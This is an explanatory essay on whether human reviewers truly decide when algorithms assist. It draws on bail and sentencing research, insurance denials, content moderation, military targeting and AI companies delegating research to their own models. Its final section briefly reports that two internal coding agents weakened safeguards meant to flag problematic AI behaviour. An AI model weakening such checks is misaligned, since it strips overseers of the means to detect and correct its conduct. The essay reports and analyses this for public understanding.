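Requiring a human for every decision can also rule out better uses of money. In the example, careful review of the 5 per cent of cases that software flags costs $2,000 a day, less than twice as much as ten-second approval of every case. Careful review would probably catch more mistakes if the software flagged the right cases. But the requirement would allow the ten-second approvals and forbid this approach, because 95 per cent of applicants would have no human reviewer.

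### States that compete for firms or for speed

Governments could stop firms from undercutting one another, but governments also compete with each other. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox", a scheme that lets officials relax the law for a company for one to three years. Utah waived rules that reserve prescribing for licensed professionals, and the federal Food and Drug Administration signalled it did not plan to intervene, according to AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic has since talked to regulators in Arizona and pointed to similar schemes in Texas and Wyoming.

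A state that insists on a doctor may lose the company, and its residents may envy the quicker refills in neighbouring states. A politician can also relax the requirement while praising it. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, the state senator who sponsored the sandbox law says the partnership reinforces the principle of "doctor, not device", but the later phases would let most renewals go through without a doctor. Utah's example is weak evidence that states in general will compete to loosen their rules. California and Colorado have added requirements, and a firm can't easily avoid them while it employs people or serves customers there.

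In military competition, speed takes the place of price. A commander who waits for human approval may lose to one who doesn't. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggested that each nation insist on human control of its adversaries' weapons, which would work like a mandate on both lenders. It would also have the same gap, because inspectors might confirm that an officer sits at the console but would find it much harder to learn whether the officer spends six minutes or ten seconds on each target. Armies do have their own reasons to be careful, since a mistaken strike can kill their own soldiers or start a war.

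In an experimental AI race, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were falling behind or after their opponent had chosen it. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 338 participants and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one and had a larger immediate payoff, but it raised that player's risk of a setback. Participants chose it about as often when that risk could reach 90 per cent as when it could reach 60.

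The researchers had not planned the analyses behind those last two results, and players in a game may behave differently from generals or chief executives. But if the pattern holds more widely, a government may cut human review because it believes a rival has, even if that belief is false. Reliable information about what the rival is doing could then matter as much as the rule itself.

### When careful review pays

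Some companies have brought people back although no law required it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive acknowledged that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human. Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 call-centre job cuts that year after a union disputed the bank's claim that an AI voice system had reduced calls. McClune cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will rehire 30 per cent of the employees they replace with AI by 2029.

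Customers notice at once when they call and can't reach a person, and some switch to a competitor. They can't see whether a person reviewed their rejected loan application, so this pressure mostly preserves the jobs of people who talk to customers.

Expensive failures can restore the less visible kind of review. Amazon's online shop had two outages in March 2026 and reportedly lost about 120,000 orders on one day and 6.3 million on another, according to The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The company responded with a 90-day "reset" of 335 critical systems, during which engineers needed two reviews before a change went live, NDTV reports.

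AI's role in the outages is disputed. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes a reported internal email about having senior engineers approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Amazon denied having such a requirement, and said that only one of the incidents it discussed related to AI and none involved AI-written code. Whatever the cause, Amazon paid for more human review because it could see the failure immediately and lost the sales itself. The reset was temporary, so it doesn't show that the extra review will last once memory of the outages fades.

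Liability can create the same incentive where failures are harder to see. Bauer (2026) points out in *The Institutional Window* that AI makes everybody's work look good, so clients can't tell which firms still have people able to catch its mistakes. A promise to pay damages can reveal this, because a firm that catches fewer mistakes would have to charge more to match it. Suppose an AI fails in 10 per cent of jobs, and one firm's staff catch 80 per cent of the failures while another's catch 20 per cent. Promising $10,000 for every failure that reaches a client would cost the first firm an average of $200 per job and the second $800.

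Contract law limits this remedy. A client who can prove fault only half the time needs a promised sum of twice the loss to be fully compensated, but American and British courts may refuse to enforce a sum they regard as a penalty. In Bauer's illustrative calculations, none of the US business contracts met the condition. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the basic argument doesn't depend on that.

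Insurance can encourage human review or substitute for it. An insurer that expects review to prevent claims can charge lower premiums to firms that do it well. Doctronic has arranged a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its AI, according to IT Brief UK. The policy should make it easier to compensate an injured patient, but it also removes one reason to keep a doctor in the process.

Professional licensing protects a professional's role only as long as the government is willing to enforce it, and it gave doctors in Utah less protection than they might have expected. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reports that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board called for a halt to the programme in a letter in March. The head of the board said he and his colleagues had learned of the programme from the news. State officials later set up a joint working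 group with the board, but the programme continued.

Competition preserves careful human review mainly when mistakes quickly cost the firm more than the review would, or when customers can judge the human's work and go elsewhere. Neither condition usually holds for job applicants or dismissed workers. They aren't the employer's customers, and an employer that wrongly rejects a good applicant may never find out. When people can't take their business elsewhere, the time a reviewer spends on each decision before signing it depends much more on regulators and courts.

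Firms that cut review also can't always restore it later. Amazon could demand a second review within days because it still employed engineers who understood the code, but Catalini and colleagues warn that automating junior work removes the training that produces future experts. In Bauer's model, staff learn only from cases the AI gets wrong, so they have to work through a larger share of cases as it improves. That share is at least 75 per cent in software, where the assumed failure rate is 30 per cent, and 92 per cent in radiology, where it is 10 per cent. Few firms that buy an AI to save labour would have radiologists work through nine out of ten scans.

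## Judges who decide with an algorithm's risk score in front of them

Courts offer the best available test of whether a human who works alongside an algorithm really makes the decision. The judge is a public official who formally decides, and the file contains both the algorithm's score and the judge's ruling. Later records show whether the defendant missed a court date or was arrested again, whereas researchers can rarely check an employer's decisions against what happened afterwards. Some courts assign cases more or less at random, which lets researchers compare how different judges treat similar people.

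Researchers can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released, so they have to estimate it, and their results differ partly because they use different methods. New arrests are also an imperfect measure of crime, since they depend partly on where the police are looking.

### From criminal record to printout

*Man and Machine*, a review of the research (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), reports that most of the tools courts use rely on traditional statistics rather than machine learning. One of the best known is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of US jurisdictions give to judges making the first bail decision. Its developers apparently used past cases to estimate how much each factor raises the odds of trouble, then rounded the results to whole numbers. A factor that roughly doubled the odds would be worth two points.

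The PSA uses the defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It produces scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, and a warning flag for violence. Each jurisdiction has its own rules for turning these into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge got a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the judge could accept, modify or ignore the recommendation.

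These scores contain real information, but not a great deal. Given two randomly chosen released defendants, one who later got into trouble and one who didn't, a coin toss would identify the riskier one half the time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools in which the scores would do so between 64 and 73 per cent of the time.

### What *State v. Loomis* required

The leading American ruling on such scores concerns the sentencing of Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors charged in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied taking part but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool, which rated him a high risk. The judge mentioned this rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis appealed,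 partly because the tool's maker treated its formula as a trade secret, so the defence could not check how it had reached the scores.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but ruled that judges may not use risk scores to decide whether to imprison somebody or for how long. Judges may consider a score when deciding whether a person can safely serve a sentence in the community, but it can't be the determining factor, and they must give independent reasons for the sentence. A presentence report that includes the scores must also warn the judge that the formula is secret, that the scores describe groups rather than individuals, that some studies suggest racial bias, that nobody had validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

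The sentencing judge said at a later hearing that the score only corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. That may well be true, but no one can check it, and even the judge may not know. Because a judge can nearly always find other reasons for a sentence in a criminal file, *Loomis* has much the same weakness as SB 947's corroboration rule. Researchers have to compare many cases to find out whether scores change decisions.

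### Kentucky and Virginia, where the effect faded

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions. Its tool added up points and sorted defendants into low, moderate and high risk, as the Minneapolis Fed explains. Judges were supposed to release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson studied the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using records of more than a million criminal cases. She found that judges changed how they set bail, but the number of people released rose only slightly, and the change wore off as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences before trial also increased.

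Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by 4 percentage points, from 63 to 67 per cent. The reformers might have expected a rise of 37 points, which is what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendation.

Virginia introduced risk scores for sentencing in the early 2000s, mainly to keep low-risk nonviolent offenders out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared people whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for a recommendation of an alternative to prison. The two groups were otherwise almost identical, so the recommendation probably caused any difference in their sentences. Those who just qualified for the recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to go to prison or jail, and their sentences were about 23 per cent shorter.

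The scores clearly influenced judges, but fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative received one. Judges also sent more high-scoring people to prison, so the total number imprisoned for nonviolent crimes stayed the same. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, as it should have if the scores had helped judges pick out the most dangerous people. Judges also appeared to use the scores less over time.

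This is partly because judges were lenient towards young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so the algorithm gave them high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for a lighter sentence. If judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of imprisonment would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants', but it rose by 4.

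Other judges may have departed from the scores for less considered reasons. Garrett and Monahan found in *Judging Risk* that Virginia judges varied widely in how they used the scores and disagreed about whether to use them at all. A defendant's sentence could therefore depend on the judge's view of risk assessment.

### Two randomised trials

Before-and-after comparisons of a reform can mislead, because other things change at the same time. A research group based mainly at Harvard avoided this problem by running randomised trials of the PSA. In Dane County, court staff gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from that trial. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 from a similar trial in four Utah counties, where judges decided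 from an online file without a hearing.

The researchers could work out the PSA's recommendation in every case, including those where the judge never saw it. The table gives shares of all cases, calculated from the researchers' counts and percentages.

| | Dane County | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommends release without cash bail | 64% | 65% |
| Judge requires cash bail, without seeing the PSA | 25.2% | 81.7% |
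| Judge requires cash bail, after seeing the PSA | 25.6% | 76.4% |
| Judge's decision differs from the PSA's, without seeing it | 30.1% | 57.7% |
| Judge's decision differs from the PSA's, after seeing it | 24.5% | 51.7% |

In both places, seeing the recommendation increased judges' agreement with it by only about 6 cases in every hundred. Judges in Dane County followed the recommendation 75 per cent of the time when they had it, but they would have made the same decision in 70 per cent of cases without it. Employers and regulators who only count how often a reviewer agrees with a machine don't know how often the reviewer would have reached the same decision alone, so they can't tell how much the machine influenced the result.

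The judges' decisions also differed between the two places far more than the recommendations did. The PSA recommended release without cash bail in about two-thirds of cases in both, but judges in Utah required cash about three times as often as judges in Dane County. Defendants and local rules also differed, so the courts' attitudes can't explain the whole gap. Still, the local court evidently mattered much more than whether its judges saw a score.

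Judges in Dane County made wrong decisions about as often with the PSA risk score as without it. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone who then got into trouble. Following the PSA every time would have been worse, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who didn't need it to stay out of trouble. Llama 3, a language model released in 2024, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same facts. The analysis used interim data from about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, so the final results may differ.

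### Whether judges' overrides improve on the algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) reached a much less flattering conclusion about judges. It covered 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges handled in a large mid-Atlantic US city between 2016 and 2020. The judges received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. They overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

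A lenient judge will release more people who then miss court or are arrested again, even if that judge is good at predicting who will. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, for example, the algorithm would have released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. The judge did better than the algorithm if fewer of the judge's 80 missed court or were arrested again. The researchers could not observe how people would have behaved if the algorithm would have released them but the judge had jailed them, so they estimated this from cases assigned almost at random to more lenient judges.

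Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, their overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among people released by 2.4 percentage points. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm. All the judges could see facts that the algorithm ignored, such as signs of mental illness, homelessness or the details of the charge, but the best judges seem to have known which of these mattered. The others gave too much weight to weak signals such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. When the researchers surveyed the judges, the less skilled ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race, and the skilled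 ones to mental health, drug use and money.

A court would struggle to identify the skilled judges from their CVs. Their politics and years of experience were similar to those of the other judges, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Only comparing their decisions with what happened afterwards revealed the difference in skill.

These results don't necessarily contradict those from Dane County. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well judges and the algorithm ranked defendants by risk. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations, including how often it recommended cash bail. Even if a score ranks defendants well, the recommendations based on it can call for cash bail too often if local rules set the cutoff too low.

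### Race, elections and political cover

Judges also apply the same score differently to black and white defendants. In Kentucky, Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for black defendants than for white ones with the same score. Stevenson told The Intercept (2020) that judges took "moderate risk" to mean low risk when the defendant was white and higher risk when the defendant was black. In Virginia, racial gaps in sentencing did not detectably widen statewide, but they did in the courts that responded most to the scores. Black defendants there had higher scores on average, and judges were more willing to overlook a high score if the defendant was white.

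Some people who most want a human to decide may be hoping for mercy. These findings suggest that judges do use their discretion to show mercy, but don't offer it equally.

A recommendation can also change what a judge risks by being lenient. If a released defendant commits a serious crime, newspapers and political opponents may blame the judge, but hardly anyone hears about a person jailed unnecessarily. Albright compared Kentucky cases with and without a recommendation and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases. This effect was separate from the information in the score. Albright attributes it to judges having less to fear from a mistake when they follow a recommendation.

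Virginia may be another example. Its risk score for sex offenders could only raise the sentence that the guidelines allowed, yet their sentences fell overall. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges political protection if they wanted to be lenient. This would be Elish's moral crumple zone in reverse, since some of the blame for a judge's decision would fall on the score.

Voters can also push judges to follow an algorithm's recommendations. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed. The judges may simply have wanted to look tough, but public scrutiny still made them exercise less independent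 judgement for a few weeks.

### Discretion for its own sake, or for its results

Judges overrule scores so often that they are clearly more than a formality. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no sign in the research as a whole that judges rely too heavily on these tools, which is unusual because researchers have found so much automation bias elsewhere. Judges have more authority than a warehouse manager or a job-centre clerk, and according to The Intercept they face no penalty for ignoring a score. But overruling scores often doesn't improve the results, so the value of that freedom depends on what the public wants from a judge.

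Defenders of discretion can point to Virginia's young defendants. The score predicts whether someone will reoffend, but a sentence also has to reflect how much the person is to blame. Being 19 raises the risk but reduces the blame. A judge who keeps a 19-year-old out of prison despite a high score may understand the score but think something else matters more. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research may have exaggerated judges' mistakes by overlooking such motives. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) estimate that strictly following the scores would have reduced imprisonment in Virginia but lengthened sentences for the young. People who want a human judge may accept a few bad predictions in exchange for someone who can take age into account and answer for the decision.

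This defence is weaker for bail. In the mid-Atlantic city, the law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new crime. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they compared defendants of the same race, age and education who faced equally serious charges, so sympathy for the young doesn't explain the judges' poor record. Someone who goes to jail because the judge had a disturbing case the week before gains nothing from having a human decide. Better predictions could also bring large benefits. In a simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), a machine-learning algorithm could have either cut crime by defendants awaiting trial (measured mainly by missed court dates) by up to 24.7 per cent or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 per cent.

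But judging by results still requires someone to decide which results matter. Imai and colleagues point out that an ordinary risk score predicts what a defendant will do if released without bail, not whether bail would change that. Some people would stay out of trouble either way, some would reoffend either way, and bail might make others more likely to reoffend. The PSA made Utah's harsh judges slightly more lenient, so whether it improved their decisions depends on how much harm one thinks unnecessary cash bail does.

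The same choice affects the comparison in Dane County. For missed court dates, judges clearly did better than the PSA alone only if requiring cash bail unnecessarily is counted as at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. Statisticians have no special authority to choose that ratio, and a legislature could reasonably set it at 1 or at 5.

The case for discretion is therefore stronger in sentencing, where the law requires a moral judgement, than in decisions such as bail, where it requires a prediction. But banning all overrides for bail would also stop the one judge in ten who improves on the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching other judges what the best ones do, and constraining the worst if that fails. Courts would first have to measure each judge's overrides, and few judges would welcome that.

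### When the machine writes the reasons

A risk score gives a judge one number and a recommendation, but the judge still has to explain the ruling. Language models can draft that explanation, as well as research the law and summarise the evidence. In a UNESCO survey published in 2024, 44 per cent of the judges, prosecutors and other court professionals who replied had used AI tools such as ChatGPT for work. Only 9 per cent said their organisation had given them guidelines or training.

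In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, each withdrew a ruling after lawyers pointed out serious errors, including quotations that did not exist. In letters to the chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, they said that an intern had used ChatGPT in one case and a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, in the other. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks. The lawyers noticed the errors because they knew the cases and had a reason to read closely. They would have found it much harder to spot a poor argument supported by genuine quotations.

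A draft may also steer a judge more than a score does. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran tested this indirectly in *Judge AI* (2025) by giving GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were swayed by whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, while the model followed precedent regardless. Lawyers disagree about which is better judging, but a judge who routinely adopted such drafts would give up, perhaps without noticing, the responsiveness to the defendant that defenders of discretion value most.

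Court rules almost always reserve the decision for a human. Interim guidance for the US federal courts, issued in July 2025, warns judges not to delegate core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. China's Supreme People's Court ruled in 2022 that AI may assist judges but never replace them, however far the technology advances. The EU's AI Act treats systems that help judges research or interpret facts and law as high-risk, and its preamble says that a human must still make the final decision. In California, a rule that took effect in September 2025 requires courts that allow generative AI to adopt a policy on it, but only an advisory standard covers judges' use of AI in deciding cases.

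These rules protect the judge's office, much as Albania's Constitutional Court protected the office of minister, but they provide little means of checking whether the judge or an AI did the thinking. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes them personally responsible for everything published in their name, but doesn't generally oblige them to describe the research or preparation behind a judgment. Researchers could study risk scores because the case files contained both the recommendation and the ruling. If courts don't keep an AI's first draft, nobody can calculate how often judges change it, and review by judges, the best-measured human checkpoint, will become as hard to study as review by a private employer. Courts could avoid this by storing the draft with the case file, even if it stayed confidential for some years.

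### An arbitrator that drafts the award

Private arbitration has gone further than the courts. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which runs a large share of US commercial arbitration, introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that the parties agree to settle on documents alone. The system summarises each side's claims, weighs the evidence and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the draft, can revise it, and issues the final decision.

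That arbitrator is a human in the loop. Both sides choose the process knowingly, unlike a job applicant or a criminal defendant, and a contractor waiting for payment may care more about speed than about who reviewed the invoices. But the service is attractive largely because it saves human time, so its arbitrators face the same cost pressure as other human reviewers. Their review also matters more than it would in a court, because American courts can set aside an arbitration award only on narrow grounds, which usually don't include an ordinary mistake about the facts or the law. How often arbitrators change draft awards, and how often they are right to do so, would be more informative about the service than a human signature.

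### What the public expects of a judge

Verasight's *How Americans want AI handled in politics and public life* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 American adults, found that 50 per cent expected AI to have a minimal effect on judges' decisions, while 31 per cent expected it to affect them to a large extent. The poll measured expectations, not preferences. Research on risk scores supports the expectation of a minimal effect, but most of it predates judges' use of language models.

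In experiments reported in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022), people rated legal proceedings led by a human judge as fairer than those led by an AI judge, but the gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave reasons that people could follow. People preferred a human more because they believed human judges are accurate and thorough than because they doubted that an AI would let people have their say. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) found, in experiments that included bail decisions, that people approved of algorithms that treated demographic groups alike.

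Judges often decide bail less thoroughly than people seem to imagine a human judge would. Judges in Utah ruled without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. In the mid-Atlantic city, hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, the defendant appeared by video link from the jail, and the judge had usually decided beforehand.

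## Consequential AI decisions that no public sees

People can press for a human decision-maker only if they know that a decision is being made. Even a bail hearing that lasts less than five minutes is public. The defendant knows that a judge has ruled, a lawyer may object, and a reporter can sit at the back of the room. Many of the decisions that organisations delegate to AI happen out of public view.

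| Kind of decision | Example | Why few people object |
|---|---|---|
| The subject never learns of it | Software ranks a job applicant 21st and nobody reads the application | The applicant sees only a polite rejection |
| The harm is spread thin | An insurer refuses to pay for a $200 blood test | An appeal takes more effort than the money seems worth |
| It happens inside an organisation | An AI company lets agents change its training code | Nobody outside applied for anything or lost anything |
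| It is secret | An army's software proposes a person to attack | Officers who talk may go to prison, and the target may be dead |
| One machine deals with another | Trading programs buy and sell within milliseconds | No person takes part while it happens |

Many decisions belong in more than one row. Those in the last row are also made too fast for a person to approve each one. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in little more than half an hour. Regulators later found that high-speed trading programs had traded more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, mostly with one another. An automatic rule at the exchange then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Nobody could have approved each trade, but the people who wrote that rule had made a useful decision in advance.

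### Insurance denials at 1.2 seconds each

In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how Cigna, a large US health insurer, refused certain claims. Its software, PxDx, compared each test or procedure with the patient's diagnosis and flagged any pair that was not on the company's list. Cigna doctors then signed the denials in batches. Internal records showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Former employees said the doctors did not open the patients' files.

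Cigna called the reporting misleading. It said that PxDx only matches codes and uses no AI, speeds up payment for common and fairly cheap services, and can't stop anyone from getting care because the review comes after treatment. Even if that is true, some patients were left with the bill. The denial letter did not include how long the doctor had spent on the review, and Cigna predicted in its own documents that only about 5 per cent of patients would appeal denials of one such test.

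A licensed doctor approved each of these denials. The doctors had the competence and formal authority for meaningful review, but lacked the time and, apparently, the information. A law requiring physician review would have helped only if it also required the doctor to read the case file.

Figures from Medicare Advantage, the private version of the US health programme for older people, suggest that many mistakes go unnoticed. The health research organisation KFF found that insurers in the programme refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients or their doctors appealed against 11.7 per cent of the refusals and won 81.7 per cent of those appeals, or about 306,000. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the share of mistakes among the other refusals is probably lower.

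A better estimate comes from federal inspectors, who took a random sample of refusals from one week in 2019 and had doctors read the files. The review found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's rules. If the same rate held in 2023, insurers wrongly refused about 416,000 requests that year. Even if every successful appeal overturned a wrongful refusal, at least 110,000 would have stood. These figures indicate how much can go wrong unseen, but they cover all refusals, whether or not an algorithm took part, so they don't show how many errors algorithms caused.

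UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long patients would need care in a nursing home or at home after leaving hospital. The company says the tool guides staff and does not decide coverage. But STAT, a medical news site, reported in 2023 that managers had told staff to keep patients' rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted number of days, so a case manager could depart from a 20-day prediction by less than five hours.

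Patients have sued both companies. In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed five of the seven claims against UnitedHealth but let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith go ahead. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a case against Cigna proceed. Neither ruling settled whether the denials were lawful. Both cases rest partly on statements in the insurers' plan documents that doctors or clinical staff would make the decisions. The lawsuits may therefore enforce a promise of human judgement, but unless a law prevents it, an insurer could promise less in next year's documents.

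### Posts that other people never see

Social media companies make far more decisions than insurers, and most of those decisions do much less harm. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of posts and other items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. At two million removals a day, that would be 200,000 to 400,000 mistakes a day. If a person spent six minutes reviewing each removal, Meta would need 25,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts every day.

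A platform usually notifies people when it removes their posts. If it instead shows a post to fewer people, the author may think nobody found it interesting, and the readers who would have seen it don't know to complain. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, restricted the account of Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal researcher, after a post about an EU proposal on child abuse material. Mekić found out because other users could no longer find the account in searches. A court in Amsterdam ruled in 2024 that X had broken EU rules, including Article 22's limits on automated decisions. Those limits apply to restrictions as well as outright bans if the effect is serious enough.

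The EU's Digital Services Act now requires a platform to tell users when it restricts the visibility of their posts, why, and whether it used automation. On most platforms, users can also complain, and software alone may not decide the complaint. This seems a sensible use of human time, because a person doesn't have to review every decision, but the users affected know enough to ask for a review. These rules don't help the readers who would otherwise have seen the posts.

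### Target lists

Military targeting has the highest stakes, and the people affected have the least chance to complain. In April 2024, two Israeli news outlets, *+972 Magazine* and Local Call, published six Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. The officers said it marked up to 37,000 people as suspects early in the war. They said reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to confirm the target was male, although the army knew the system was wrong in about a tenth of cases.

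Israel's military denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems help analysts, who must check each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the disagreement because the records are secret. If the officers are right, one person spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names could have reviewed them all in about five working weeks, and roughly 3,700 of the names would have been wrong. The public heard about the system only because people who had used it talked to a journalist.

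### How much research AI companies hand to their own models

The decisions that matter most for control of advanced AI look harmless to outsiders. Staff at an AI company choose what to train a model on, how to test it, how closely to monitor it, and when their colleagues may start using it. None of these choices turns down an applicant, as a hiring or loan decision can. But if the company delegates enough of this work to its existing models, people may understand less and less about why the next ones behave as they do.

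OpenAI has published more about this than it has to. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human help.

| Task given to agents | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

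Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in 79 per cent of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise could reflect better task choices as well as better models.

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays, or nearly 46 hours, per researcher per day. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it. Some of the work needs no checking, such as a failed experiment that the agent abandons, but researchers also have their own work to do. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median respondent said they would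 give up 40 per cent of their team's staff to keep the agents for three months.

People still make the formal decisions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier account from September, states that people set research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a very small part of what the agents wrote. More than half of the successful tasks in the category for the longest tasks needed at least one human intervention.

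This is somewhat reassuring, but a manager who decides whether to continue a training run increasingly relies on agents' reports about how it is going. The manager is like a judge working from an AI's draft, but keeps no public case file. The agents' role also seems to be growing. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI staff said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

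Claude led 26 per cent of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. To lead a task, Claude had to complete most of it from a broad instruction, under human supervision. The figure relies partly on Claude's own ratings of the work, so an independent check would be useful. In one of the company's examples, Claude finds a fault in a data pipeline, repairs it, tests the repair, and then asks an engineer whether to put it into use. Whether the engineer's approval is a meaningful check depends on how much of the repair they read. This is worth questioning because, in Anthropic's own test of approval requests, most people let a plainly dangerous command through.

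An agent can also interfere with the tools used to supervise AI. EconoTimes reports that, according to OpenAI, two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour in one incident.

### What the public could read about Anthropic

Outsiders got their best view of an AI company's research from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models. Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

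On the main published measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also found that AI working without people could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training. The evidence therefore suggests a large speed-up with people still involved, but its size is uncertain.

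Readers can't check much of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what was missing, including estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld the information because it could accelerate other AI developers. This is a serious reason, since publishing ways to speed up progress could make the problem worse. But withholding the information also serves Anthropic's commercial interest, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

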